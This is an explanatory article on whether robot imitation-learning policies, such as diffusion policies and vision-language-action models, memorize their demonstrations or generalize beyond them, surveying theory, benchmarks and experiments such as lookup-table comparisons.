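# Do robot policies memorize their demonstrations, and what does that mean for claims that they generalize?

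## How does a robot learn from demonstrations, and what would count as memorizing them?

In imitation learning, a person performs a task with a robot repeatedly, a computer records each performance, and a neural network learns from the recordings to produce the movements itself. Each recording is called a demonstration, or episode. The trained network is called a policy, which is a function that takes the robot's sensor readings as input and outputs its next movements. Most current research on robot manipulation (grasping and moving objects) uses this method.

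A policy that succeeds may have learned something general from its demonstrations, such as how to find a cup and close a gripper around it, or it may just reproduce stretches of the recordings. Researchers disagree about how much of each happens, partly because they use "memorize" for several different behaviors. Telling these behaviors apart requires knowing something about what the recordings contain and how training uses them.

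### From a recording to a rollout

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies memorization using the task of picking up a cup. The researchers recorded 30 demonstrations, each with the cup at a different place on the table, using one fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist.

People usually make such recordings by teleoperation, steering the robot by remote control. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built a teleoperation system called ALOHA for under $20,000 and described it in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. The operator moves a small "leader" arm by hand, and a larger "follower" arm copies the angle of every joint. Fifty times a second, the computer saves an observation (the camera images and the follower's joint angles) and an action (the leader's joint angles). Using the leader's angles as the action preserves information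 about how hard to grip. When the gripper closes on the cup, the follower's fingers stop at the cup's wall while the operator keeps squeezing, and the gap between the two positions determines how hard the motors press. At 50 observation-action pairs a second, a ten-second pick-up yields 500 pairs, and 30 such pick-ups yield 15,000.

Behavior cloning turns the pairs into a policy through ordinary supervised learning, the method also used to train networks to label photographs. The network receives a recorded observation, and training adjusts its parameters to make the demonstrator's action more probable. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the objective as maximizing the sum of log π(aₜ | oₜ) over all recorded pairs, where oₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ is the demonstrator's action,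 and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. No term in the sum depends on whether the robot lifts the cup. A network could do very well on this objective either by storing all 15,000 pairs and returning the recorded action for each, or by locating the cup and working out a path to it.

The two networks can behave differently only in a rollout, which is one attempt at the task by the trained policy. Someone sets a cup on the table, the policy receives the current observation, the robot carries out the resulting action, a new observation arrives, and the loop repeats until the robot has lifted the cup or time runs out. The policy's errors now affect what it observes next. If the gripper ends up five millimeters to the left of every recorded path, the next image is one that no recording contains, the next action is likely to be slightly worse, and the arm drifts further.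 Roboticists call this compounding error.

Action chunks are a common remedy. The policy outputs the next k actions at once, and the robot executes some or all of them before the policy takes in a new observation. Within a chunk the robot moves open-loop, meaning that new images don't affect the movement. With k = 25 and every chunk executed in full, the ten-second pick-up needs 20 predictions, where a single-step policy needs 500. Zhao and colleagues introduced chunks partly to reduce the number of predictions and partly to handle pauses. An operator who hesitates above the cup produces a run of nearly identical observations, so a policy that predicts one step at a time has little information about when to end the pause. A chunk can span the pause and the movement after it. Researchers still dispute why chunks help. Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunks reduce compounding error but reject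 the smaller number of predictions as the explanation. The practice itself is largely undisputed, and nearly every large robot policy since 2023 uses it.

A chunk's format matters for memorization because each chunk is a short segment of movement, cut from a recording during training, that a network could in principle store and reproduce whole.

### Diffusion policies and vision-language-action models

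People do the same task in different ways. One recording may show the arm reaching around the cup from the left and another from the right, and a network that outputs the average of the two will drive the gripper into the cup. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the diffusion policy, which avoids this by starting from random numbers. The policy fills a chunk with noise, and a network that also receives the current observation estimates how much of each number is noise. The policy removes part of the estimated noise and repeats the process until a usable movement remains. Different random starts can produce the left-hand reach or the right-hand one. In training, the computer adds known noise ε to a recorded chunk A and adjusts the network to recover ε from the noisy chunk A + ε, the observation and the noise level. The loss is the squared difference between the true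 noise and the estimate. Flow-matching policies are similar, but their network learns the direction in which to push the random numbers.

A policy for a single task usually learns from very little data, and the typical range is 50 to 200 demonstrations according to He and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues used 50 for a typical task, which is about ten minutes of recording. Chi and colleagues used 90 for pouring a liquid with a real robot, 250 for flipping a mug with one, and 200 for most of their simulated tasks. ChicGrasp, a more recent diffusion-policy system for lifting poultry carcasses, learned from 100, according to *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026).

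A vision-language-action model (VLA) is built from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. It is adapted to output robot actions, so the policy responds to a written instruction as well as to the cameras. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from the company Physical Intelligence. The model joins a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters to an "action expert" of 860 million, which generates chunks of 50 steps by flow matching. The robot executes 15 or 25 of those steps before switching to a new chunk, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on a robot that runs at 50 steps a second. The training data cover many tasks and several kinds of robot, and include failed attempts and videos of people. Google DeepMind (2026) also presented two VLAs in July 2026, one that controls whole humanoid robots and a smaller one that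 adapts to an unfamiliar robot with a few hours of data. In November, Parada (2026) announced the successor, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

The size of these training sets does not remove the small-data problem altogether. Developers commonly fine-tune a VLA, which means that they continue its training on demonstrations of the particular tasks they care about, and at that stage each task may again have only a few dozen recordings. (π0.7 is meant to work without this step.)

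### LIBERO, the common yardstick

Much of the evidence about VLAs comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it for research on lifelong learning, where a robot should learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by teleoperation. VLA developers now mostly use LIBERO to test skill, by fine-tuning on the demonstrations and counting successes.

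The tasks fall into suites, and each of the first three varies one thing. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls on the table and the instruction specifies which one by its location. LIBERO-Object changes the object the robot must pick up. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout but changes what the robot should do with them, such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. These three suites and LIBERO-Long, whose tasks chain several steps together, have ten tasks each. The remaining 90 tasks, called LIBERO-90, are a mix of short tasks.

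The score is a success rate. The simulator has a list of conditions for each task, such as the ketchup being in the basket, and a rollout succeeds if all of them become true before time runs out. How the robot got there doesn't affect the score. In the usual protocol, as Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) describe it in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, a policy gets 50 rollouts on each of the 40 tasks outside LIBERO-90, from a fixed set of starting states. The training set for those 40 tasks has 1,693 episodes. *Libra-VLA* (2026) gives its size as 273,465 frames, recorded at ten per second, which is a little over seven and a half hours of movement. Recent VLAs score nearly 100%. Grachev and colleagues measured 97.7% for π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, and 97.5% for a model called MolmoAct2. The test tasks are the training tasks with small shifts in where the objects start, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues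 (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*.

### From replay to generalization

A policy could get a score like that in several ways, which differ in how far the robot's movement can depart from the recordings and are listed here roughly in that order.

The simplest method is open-loop replay, in which the robot plays back one whole recorded episode without looking at the scene. It can pick up a cup that stands where it stood in the recording, but if someone has moved the cup by ten centimeters, the gripper closes on empty air and the arm still makes the lifting motion. A slightly better version uses the first camera image to select the most suitable of the 30 episodes, but the movement is fixed from then on.

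A policy that recalls copies one chunk at a time. Each time it takes an observation, it in effect finds the most similar recorded observation and outputs a near copy of the chunk that followed it. Half a second later it does this again, and the best match may come from a different episode. A programmer can build such a policy explicitly, as a table of observations and chunks. A neural network has no visible table, so saying that it recalls means that it maps inputs to outputs as if it had one. Recall becomes more like replay as chunks get longer, and the two are the same when a chunk is as long as the episode.

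Interpolation blends recorded actions. Suppose the cup stands halfway between two recorded positions. A nearest-neighbor policy, as Grachev and colleagues define it, retrieves several similar observations and outputs the average of their action chunks, giving more weight to the closer observations. This should move the gripper to a point roughly midway. The policy can produce this unrecorded movement without understanding what a cup is, but it cannot reach beyond the region that the recordings span. Blending also fails when the neighbors differ in kind, as with the reaches from the left and from the right. Whether interpolation counts as memorization is partly a matter of taste, and keeping it separate from recall avoids having to decide.

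The kind of generalization that matters for claims about these systems is success where no recorded movement would work, whether copied or lightly blended with others. For example, the cup might stand well outside the area the demonstrations covered, or it might be a tall mug that the gripper has to take by the handle, when every recording shows a paper cup. The instruction might be to push the cup aside, or the task might combine recorded skills, such as putting the cup into a drawer when the recordings show cups being lifted and bowls being put into drawers. A policy could have some of these abilities without the others, so it might handle new positions and still fail on every new instruction.

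A new picture does not always require a new movement, though. If the tablecloth changes color and the cup stays put, the old action chunk still works, so a policy succeeds if it matches the scene to the right recording. This is a useful kind of generalization in perception, but a policy can do it while only recalling movements.

A robot that only recalls its demonstrations can still respond to changes, because it looks again before each chunk of movement. Suppose the cup stands one centimeter to the right of place 12, toward place 13. At the first look, the closest match is the start of episode 12, so the arm starts along that path. Halfway there, the wrist camera shows the cup further to the right than it was at that stage of episode 12, and the closest match is now a frame from the middle of episode 13. The robot takes its next chunk from that frame, which moves the gripper to the right.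 If someone slides the cup across the table during the reach, the same thing happens on a larger scale, and the arm appears to follow the cup. In both cases the robot corrects an error using only demonstrated movements in a new order, which He and colleagues call reactivity without action generalization.

The form of the commands can also help. When actions are target joint positions, as in ALOHA, executing a recalled chunk of actions pulls an arm that has drifted slightly off the recorded path back toward it.

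A recall policy may seem to try again after a missed grasp. The cup is still standing on the table, and if that part of the image dominates the match, the closest recording is one from before the grasp, so the arm reaches again. If the closed gripper dominates, the closest recording is one of a successful lift, so the arm rises with an empty gripper. An onlooker would probably call the first robot persistent and the second one stupid, though both are following the recording that best matches the current image.

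This is why a high success rate alone cannot place a policy on the ladder. For example, the demonstrations might place the cup on a square grid, with two centimeters between neighboring positions, and the gripper might succeed whenever it closes within 1.5 centimeters of the cup's center. Every point inside the grid is then within about 1.4 centimeters of a recorded position, so recall would score 100% there. Interpolation and real skill at finding cups would score the same, as would replay if the first image selects the right episode. More rollouts inside the grid would make the 100% more certain but would not show which of these explains it.

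Failures are also hard to interpret. Suppose the robot reaches for an empty part of the table instead of the cup. It may be reproducing a recorded chunk. But if the cup stood on a blue coaster in every demonstration, and the robot is now reaching for the coaster without the cup, the policy may be steering toward the coaster, possibly along a path that nobody recorded. The coaster would be a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right action during training but was not the reason the action was right. To separate these cases, a tester has to compare the executed movement with the recordings, or arrange the scene so that recall, interpolation and generalization would send the gripper to different places.

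## Why would training on few demonstrations produce a lookup table?

There is a theoretical reason to expect diffusion policies to recall their demonstrations. For a finite set of recordings, the function that minimizes the training loss has an exact formula, and a policy that followed it would output only action chunks from those recordings. Trained networks only approximate this function, but the approximation tends to be closer when a large network is trained for a long time on little data, as is usually the case in robot learning.

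### The best possible denoiser

Subtracting the network's noise estimate from a noisy chunk gives a guess at the clean one. Because the training loss is a squared error, the best guess is an average over all the stored chunks, weighted by how likely each is to be the source of the noisy one. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so a nearby stored chunk is a likelier source than a distant one. For stored chunks a₁ to a_N and a noisy chunk x, the best guess is

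D(x) = w₁a₁ + … + w_N a_N, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − aᵢ‖ is the distance between x and aᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, prove an equivalent formula. Flow matching, the method in many VLAs, leads to the same kind of average.

Suppose the dataset contains only two actions, +1 for reaching around the cup from the right and −1 for reaching around it from the left. Suppose also that the noisy value is 0.2. At σ = 1, the weights are about 0.60 and 0.40, and the guess is about 0.20. At σ = 0.2, the exponents are −8 and −18, so +1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of −1, and the guess is about 1.00.

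If each denoising step halves σ and moves the value halfway to the current guess, the example runs as follows:

| σ | Noisy value | Best guess at the clean action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.0625 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The value approaches +1. A value that starts below zero ends at −1, and only one that starts at exactly zero stays there. Baptista and colleagues prove more generally that denoising without added randomness ends either on a stored point or on a boundary equally far from two or more stored points, whatever the starting point. They conjecture that a random start has zero probability of ending on a boundary, and their simulations are consistent with this.

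This collapse is also how a diffusion policy commits to the left or the right, since one stored action wins as the noise shrinks.

The collapse is sharper for real chunks because they contain many numbers. A 25-step chunk for a seven-joint arm has 175. Suppose that, for each number, the noisy chunk's squared difference from chunk A is 0.01 smaller than its squared difference from chunk B. At σ = 0.2, one number favors A by a factor of 1.13, and all 175 together favor it by a factor of about three billion.

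### One stored action per observation

A policy also receives an observation, which simplifies the formula further. Baptista and colleagues show that, at an observation from the dataset, the exact minimizer averages only over chunks that share that observation. In the cup dataset of 15,000 pairs, practically no two observations are identical, because camera images contain noise and joint angles differ in their last decimals. The average therefore has one term, with a weight of 1, and from any random start the policy outputs the chunk that followed that observation in the recording. This is a lookup table with 15,000 rows. Each row holds only the direction the operator took on that occasion, even if the operator goes the other way half the time.

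The loss has no term for observations outside the dataset, so minimizing it does not determine the policy's output for them. The network still produces an output, which depends on how it interpolates between the training examples.

Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested this reasoning at MIT by varying k, the number of recorded actions per observation. Ordinary robot data have k = 1. The researchers wanted policies that reproduce the full variety of a demonstrator's behavior, so they compared three distributions of actions at the same observation: the demonstrator's (E), the k recorded actions (P) and the policy's (π). Their measure was the Wasserstein distance W₁, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. By the triangle inequality,

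W₁(π, E) ≤ W₁(π, P) + W₁(P, E)

The left side is the policy's error. The first term on the right is small if the policy copies its data, and the second depends only on how well k recordings represent the demonstrator. Applying the inequality to another side of the triangle gives a lower bound, so the policy's error must lie within W₁(π, P) of W₁(P, E). Suppose the demonstrator goes to +1 and −1 equally often but the dataset holds only +1. Half the probability is then a distance of 2 from where it should be, so W₁(P, E) = 1. A policy that matches its data to within 0.05 has an error between 0.95 and 1.05, and further training on the same data can't fix that. (A robot that always goes right may still pick up the cup every time. The error concerns variety.)

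For the experiment, the researchers invented a task in which each observation and each action consists of 16 numbers. An action succeeds if its first number falls in one of four narrow intervals, whose positions depend only on the first number of the observation. The action's other 15 numbers can take any value. The demonstrator picks one of the four intervals at random and fills in the other 15 numbers at random. A policy is very unlikely to match all 16 numbers of a stored action by chance, so a close match is good evidence of copying.

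Each dataset had 1,000 observation-action pairs, with k actions per observation, so k = 1, 10 and 100 gave 1,000, 100 and 10 observations. The researchers drew 1,000 actions from each policy at each training observation they tested, and counted an action as retrieved if it was very close to a stored one. The stricter threshold was 5% of the average distance between two of the demonstrator's own actions. All three policies had high retrieval rates, while essentially none of the demonstrator's fresh actions came that close to a stored one. The k = 1 policy put all its valid actions into one of the four valid intervals, while the k = 100 policy, which had more stored actions to copy at each observation, spread them evenly over all four.

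Farther from the training observations, the k = 1 policy still produced practically the same action every time for a given observation, but its actions matched stored actions less and less. They were also often wrong. At 58% of the new observations, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 actions fell into any valid interval, while the same was true at under 1% of observations for the other two policies. So the lookup-table description fits this policy well at its training observations but less well farther from them.

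With 100,000 pairs, retrieval fell to nearly zero even at k = 1, and the k = 1 policy matched the others in variety and error. Its error was far below W₁(P, E) for a single recorded action. The lower bound allows this only if the policy's actions differ from the stored ones, so the policy must have combined information from many observations.

The figure of 100,000 doesn't carry over to other tasks. Chew Chia and colleagues also simulated a two-dimensional robot that unloads four boxes from a truck, and trained a standard policy on 370,000 pairs. In a new scene where the demonstrator used four different grasps, all ten actions sampled from this policy approached the same grasp. A policy trained on ten recorded actions per observation reached three of the four. Low variety is expected if a policy memorizes, but it isn't a direct measurement of copying. The 370,000 pairs came from only 2,000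 problem instances, and neighboring moments in an episode are nearly the same, so the number of pairs overstates how much the data vary.

### What keeps trained networks away from the formula

The exact formula is hard for a network to learn because its output jumps abruptly. In the two-action example at σ = 0.05, moving the noisy value from −0.01 to +0.01 flips the best guess from about −1 to about +1. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) argue in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* that networks learn a smoother version, in which several nearby samples keep some influence, and that this is why image generators can produce new images.

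In a policy with one action per observation, the right output for an observation is the same stored chunk whatever the noisy value, so the network's output has to jump as the observation changes rather than as the noisy value changes. If the cups in two recordings stood two centimeters apart and the operator reached for both in the same way, the chunks are similar, and a smooth function can fit both and should interpolate between them. If the operator went left in one and right in the other, the function has to change abruptly somewhere between two similar images to fit both. Results from image generation are therefore a guide to what robot policies do, though the numbers don't apply to them.

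A network with too few parameters can't represent the jumps. In an example from He and colleagues, a network of about 9.5 million parameters trained on 20 points from a star-shaped outline reproduced those points, and with 100,000 points it traced the whole star. A network of about 146 parameters gave erratic output with 20 points and something like a hexagon with 100,000. Baptista and colleagues trained image generators of very different sizes on just two pictures, each with a square in one corner. All of them ended up producing only those two pictures, and the larger networks did so after less training. Limited capacity probably does little to prevent memorization in robotics, since a typical diffusion policy has over 100 million parameters, by He and colleagues' account, and at most a few hundred demonstrations.

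Training time matters more. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 4 million parameters on small grayscale photographs of faces and varied the number of photographs, n. The network began generating good faces after about 100,000 training steps regardless of n, but it began copying its training photographs after about 300 × n steps. With 1,000 photographs, it therefore produced good new faces between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 photographs it did so until about 3 million steps. By the same figures, with fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would start before the faces were good.

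Bonnaire and colleagues call this implicit dynamical regularization. Networks tend to learn broad, smooth patterns first, which are nearly the same for any sample of faces, and learn the sharp details of individual photographs only much later. Stopping training in between avoids copying, even if the network is large enough to memorize everything. The delay also appeared when every training step used the whole dataset, so seeing each photograph less often doesn't fully explain it. They expect that above some larger n, which depends on the network, copying never starts because the network can no longer represent the formula.

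This suggests another explanation for the MIT result. All the policies for the 16-number task trained for 5 million steps, so with 1,000 pairs, the network trained on each pair over a million times. If copying starts 100 times later with 100 times the data, the network trained on 100,000 pairs might also start copying after much longer training.

According to He and colleagues, developers usually train diffusion policies past the point where overfitting begins, until error is low on the training data and high on held-out data, and the policies seem to need this to perform well. Two results suggest that this much training may be less necessary than it appears.

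Chew Chia and colleagues found that, on the truck task, the standard policy produced more varied actions after 20,000 training steps than after 100,000 and succeeded about as often. Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-DP*, added a penalty to the loss that grows as the network's weights move away from their starting distribution. Their policies succeeded more often than standard diffusion policies on several simulated tasks, with the largest gains where demonstrations were few. They measured prediction error and success, so we don't know whether their policies also copied less.

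One stopping point for training may not suit a whole dataset. In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in theory and in experiments with pictures of clothing that a diffusion model learns and then memorizes the more varied classes first, so it can be copying one class while it has barely learned another.

Copying also depends on how crowded the data are around a point. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, start from the exact formula and consider the expected number of training examples within a fixed distance of that point, which is the size of the dataset times the probability that a random example falls that close. In their idealized setting, with very many dimensions, this number is either close to zero or enormous. The model copies training examples where the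 number is close to zero, because isolated examples dominate there, and interpolates where it is enormous, because many examples contribute.

Their experiments with small photographs showed the same pattern, but the change was gradual, not sharp as in the theory. A single model produced both copies and new images, and the copies were mostly of isolated training images. Pictures of trucks and cars, which differ a lot from one another, were copied more often than pictures of airplanes and ships, many of which share a blue background.

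A robot policy could likewise memorize in one part of a movement and generalize in another. If all 30 cup demonstrations start from the same rest position, the recordings are close together at the start of the reach and spread out as the gripper nears the different cups. The policy might then blend recordings early in the movement and copy one of them at the end, where precision matters most.

### Which stored observation counts as similar?

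The theory so far concerns which action follows from a given observation. It doesn't explain which row of the lookup table a new observation will retrieve. For a robot in a room that changes, this may matter more than whether the policy copies its demonstrations.

Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, use the formula itself as a robot policy, with no neural network. They multiply each stored chunk's weight by exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖²/2h²), where z describes the current observation, zᵢ describes the stored one, and h sets how quickly influence fades with distance. Jia, Zhang and Manchester (2026), in *Behavioral Denoising*, show that sampling from such a policy returns roughly one stored chunk, and that chunks from closer observations are more likely to be selected. Even an average of the chunks would stay within the range they span.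 For example, if the stored actions are +1 and −1, no positive weights that sum to 1 can produce 1.5. Mishra and Manchester's version adds some smoothing, which allows blends within that range.

Preparing the data took half a second, while training a comparable neural diffusion policy took more than four hours. In simulation, the policy received the positions of the objects as numbers. On Square, where the robot fits a square nut over a peg, it succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 93% and 89% for two neural diffusion policies. A simpler policy that copied only the nearest match succeeded in 14%, which suggests that blending helps considerably, although the two policies also differ in other ways. On Can, where the robot moves a can into a bin, the policy succeeded in only 29% of attempts, compared with 96% and 100% for the neural policies. Mishra and Manchester suspect that the can's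 wider range of starting positions caused the drop. They conclude that the bottleneck is judging how close an observation is to the stored ones, since weighted averages of robot actions are often reasonable actions.

Camera images make that judgment much harder. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, nearly all images are about equally far apart, so raw distance carries little information. A trained network compares images through learned features, which the formula for the actions doesn't determine. Merger and Goldt acknowledge the same limitation in their own theory, which measures distance between raw images, while a real model may use a more compact representation.

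Suppose one recording shows a cup at place 12 on a white tablecloth, and another shows a cup at place 25 on a green one. The robot now faces a cup at place 12 on a green tablecloth. A network whose features track the cup's position repeats the movement from the first recording, which works. A network whose features track the cloth's color repeats the movement from the second and sends the gripper to place 25, which is empty. Both networks have memorized their movements equally well, and their training loss can be equally low.

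## Do trained policies copy their demonstrations?

A policy that followed the exact formula would copy its demonstrations, but a trained network only approximates the formula. To find out whether a trained policy copies, researchers have to run it and measure how far its movements are from the recorded ones. He and colleagues did this with the cup task and concluded that their diffusion policy works as a lookup table. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested the lookup idea on a task that needs much more precision, where a nearest-neighbor policy almost always failed.

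### Thirty cups and an empty square

He and colleagues spread the 30 cup positions evenly over the table but left an empty square in the middle. They recorded only one demonstration at each position so that different ways of grasping the same cup would not confuse the comparison. They trained the policy with the standard diffusion-policy code and checked that it could reproduce all 30 demonstrations.

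Then they created situations that the recordings did not cover. They put the cup between recorded positions, moved it slowly across the empty square from a recorded position on one side to one on the other, and moved it past the edge of the recorded area until it was out of the fixed camera's view. They also altered the images by adding objects such as a hammer, changing the lighting, and replacing the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog.

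He and colleagues reasoned that a policy that generalized its actions would blend neighboring movements when the cup stood between recorded positions, get gradually worse as the cup left the recorded area, and move erratically when shown a picture of a cat. They report that the policy did none of these things. When the cup stood between four recorded positions, the robot closely followed the demonstration for one of them. When the images were strange, it tended to follow the same one or two demonstrations.

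To put a number on this, they defined a similarity score:

S = 1 − d₁ / d₁₂

The score is S = 1 − d₁/d₁₂, where d₁ is the distance between the robot's movement and the closest demonstration, averaged over matching points, and d₁₂ is the distance between that demonstration and the second-closest one. If the movement is on average 4 mm from the closest demonstration, and the two demonstrations are 80 mm apart, then S = 1 − 4/80 = 0.95. With the same 80 mm gap, a perfect copy scores 1, a movement exactly halfway between the two demonstrations is 40 mm from each and scores 0.5, and a movement 120 mm from the closest one scores −0.5.

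He and colleagues point out that the score measures how close a movement is to a recorded one, not whether it is correct. A robot that reaches for an empty part of the table along a recorded path scores close to 1. A bigger problem for their argument is that a policy that really locates the cup would also score close to 1 when the cup stands at a recorded position, because the recorded movement is a correct one there. High scores at the 30 trained positions are therefore weak evidence of copying.

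Many of the tests with disturbed images have this problem too. In a comparison of seven such scenes, the researchers kept the cup at a recorded position. The diffusion policy followed the right demonstration in five scenes, but it may simply have been robust to the disturbance. In the other two, it made a recorded movement that didn't fit the scene, which is better evidence for recall. A robust policy will also keep repeating one demonstration if the cup stays in one place, which can look like a default movement. The cat and dog pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view, so the wrist camera could still provide some information about the real scene.

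### An explicit lookup table

If the diffusion policy works as a lookup table, a real lookup table should be able to replace it. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT).

To find the recorded observation most similar to the current one, ALT uses an encoder, a network that turns the two camera images, and optionally the gripper's position and orientation, into a short list of numbers. The researchers trained the encoder by contrastive learning. They made two randomly altered copies of each recorded frame and trained the encoder to give the two copies similar lists and different frames dissimilar ones. They started from ResNet-18, an image network that had already learned general visual features from a large photo collection, which helps when there are only 30 demonstrations.

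After training, ALT encodes every recorded frame and stores the result with the demonstration's number and the frame's position in that demonstration. When the robot runs, ALT encodes the current observation and finds the closest stored frame, and the robot executes the recorded chunk of actions that followed it. If even the closest frame is too different, ALT can raise a warning instead of moving the robot.

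At the trained positions, ALT and the diffusion policy both picked up the cup every time. ALT took about 0.009 seconds to choose a chunk of actions, while the diffusion policy took about 2.65 seconds. ALT also took up 45.5 megabytes, compared with 5.3 gigabytes for the diffusion policy. He and colleagues also demonstrated ALT with a cup that someone moved during the reach, and the robot promptly changed course.

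A cruder lookup table, which compared raw pixels, found the right demonstration for every trained position but completed only 63.3% of the grasps. Even on an easy task, a lookup table's success can evidently depend on how it measures similarity.

ALT's success shows that recall is enough for this task, but it doesn't show that the diffusion policy solves the task by recall. He and colleagues make no strong claims for ALT outside this setting, and in a later version of the study they say that the approach probably won't scale well to large datasets.

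### Three policies trained on the same cups

The version for a 2026 machine-learning conference, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, adds two policies trained on the same data, ACT and GR00T N1.5. Zhao and colleagues introduced ACT along with action chunks, and GR00T N1.5 is an extensively pretrained VLA from Nvidia. The paper concludes that the diffusion policy memorizes actions and is surprisingly robust to strange images, that ACT interpolates but copes badly with such images, and that GR00T interpolates and is robust to them. In the conference slides, He and colleagues describe GR00T's behavior in unfamiliar situations as a mix of interpolation and memorization.

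The scores below come from Papernotes' *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a third-party summary of the paper, so they call for a little more caution than the paper's own text.

| Situation | Diffusion policy | ACT | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup at a trained position | 0.935 | 0.465 | 0.783 |
| Disturbed images | 0.837 | 0.278 | 0.798 |
| Cup moved across the empty square | 0.690 | 0.406 | 0.725 |
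| Cup moved off the side | 0.838 | 0.428 | 0.463 |
| Cup moved off the back | 0.875 | 0.355 | 0.745 |

A policy with perfect aim would score about 1 at a trained position, because the recorded movement is right there. ACT scored 0.465 at trained positions, which means that its movements typically differed from the nearest demonstration by more than half the gap between demonstrations. That looks more like inaccuracy than generalization. A low score is evidence of generalization only if the movement also works.

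A policy with perfect aim scores lower when the cup is between trained positions. Suppose the recorded positions form a square grid, and the distance between two movements is proportional to the distance between the two cups. A cup placed at random inside the grid is then on average 0.38 grid spacings from the nearest recorded position, which is one spacing from the second-nearest. A policy with perfect aim would average about 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The score would tend to be lower still inside the empty square, where the cup is further from any recording, although the cup's path across the square also begins and ends at recorded positions.

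The diffusion policy's 0.690 is not far above this, and a policy that only copied would score 1. In the first version of their paper, He and colleagues wrote that the policy "almost exactly reproduces one of the training action sequences" in every case, which doesn't fit an average of 0.690 well. The average doesn't show whether the policy copied at some points of the crossing and blended at others, or made movements that were wrong.

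The results for cups beyond the edge of the recorded positions are stronger evidence of recall. When the cup is one grid spacing past the last recorded position, a policy with perfect aim scores about 0, because the correct movement is as far from the nearest demonstration as that demonstration is from its neighbor. The diffusion policy averaged 0.838 and 0.875 as the cup moved away, so it stayed close to recorded movements. However, the fixed camera eventually lost sight of the cup. At that point, even a policy that generalizes well has little information about where to aim, and repeating a familiar movement may be as reasonable as anything else.

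Together, the scores suggest that the policy stays close to its recordings but sometimes departs from them, especially where it has recordings on several sides. Similarly, when He and colleagues repeated their star experiment with an ellipse, the large network trained on few points did not recover the whole ellipse, but it did fill in stretches where the points were close together. They write that memorization in diffusion models "is not absolute". The results of Chew Chia and colleagues' 16-number task are also consistent with this, since the policy's actions matched stored ones less often as the observations became less familiar.

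The cup experiment's design also favors recall, with few demonstrations, a single short task and one recording per position. The conference version adds simulated tasks, where He and colleagues also report strong similarity to the demonstrations. Papernotes gives image-observation similarities above 0.96 for Transport, a long task that requires coordination, and for Tool-Hang, where the robot inserts a hook into a stand and then hangs a tool on it. Pan and colleagues also used Tool-Hang to test the lookup explanation.

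### A task on which nearest neighbors fail

Pan and colleagues tried a nearest-neighbor policy on Tool-Hang. The policy received the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, so it did not have to interpret images. At each decision it blended the action chunks of the five most similar recorded states. The researchers tried four chunk lengths:

| Chunk length in steps | Success rate |
|---|---|
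| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 32 | 2% |

Flow-matching policies did far better on the same task. With three different network designs, their best checkpoints (saved versions of the network) succeeded in 68%, 84% and 86% of attempts. The averages over the last five checkpoints ranged from 54% to 75%. Regression policies, which used the same networks but produced the action in a single step without denoising, succeeded in 40% to 68% of attempts at their best checkpoints. So the networks had learned something that averaging the nearest recordings did not provide, and denoising explains only part of the difference.

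This is the strongest evidence that successful policies are not just lookup tables. But it is weaker than the gap between 12% and 80% makes it look, because the nearest-neighbor policy had two disadvantages.

One was its measure of similarity, which compared raw state numbers. A difference of a few millimeters between hook and hole may decide whether the insertion succeeds but add very little to the total distance. ALT's encoder learned its measure of similarity from the data, and that made a large difference on the cup task. According to Papernotes, the type of encoder also mattered, with ALT scoring 100% at the trained positions with a ResNet encoder but only 13% to 16% with vision transformers, another kind of image network.

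The other handicap was the averaging. Averaging is a form of interpolation, so Pan and colleagues did not test pure recall. Copying the single best match might have worked better, although it did much worse than blending on Mishra and Manchester's Square task.

Pan and colleagues accept that lookup might explain success on simpler tasks such as Can. Even this is uncertain, because Mishra and Manchester's closed-form policy did poorly on Can. A fairer test of He and colleagues' hypothesis on Tool-Hang would use a lookup table with a learned encoder.

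### Manifold adherence

Pan and colleagues mainly wanted to know why diffusion and flow policies sometimes outperform plain regression. They compared the two approaches on 28 benchmark tasks, using the same networks. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, and those tasks needed high precision.

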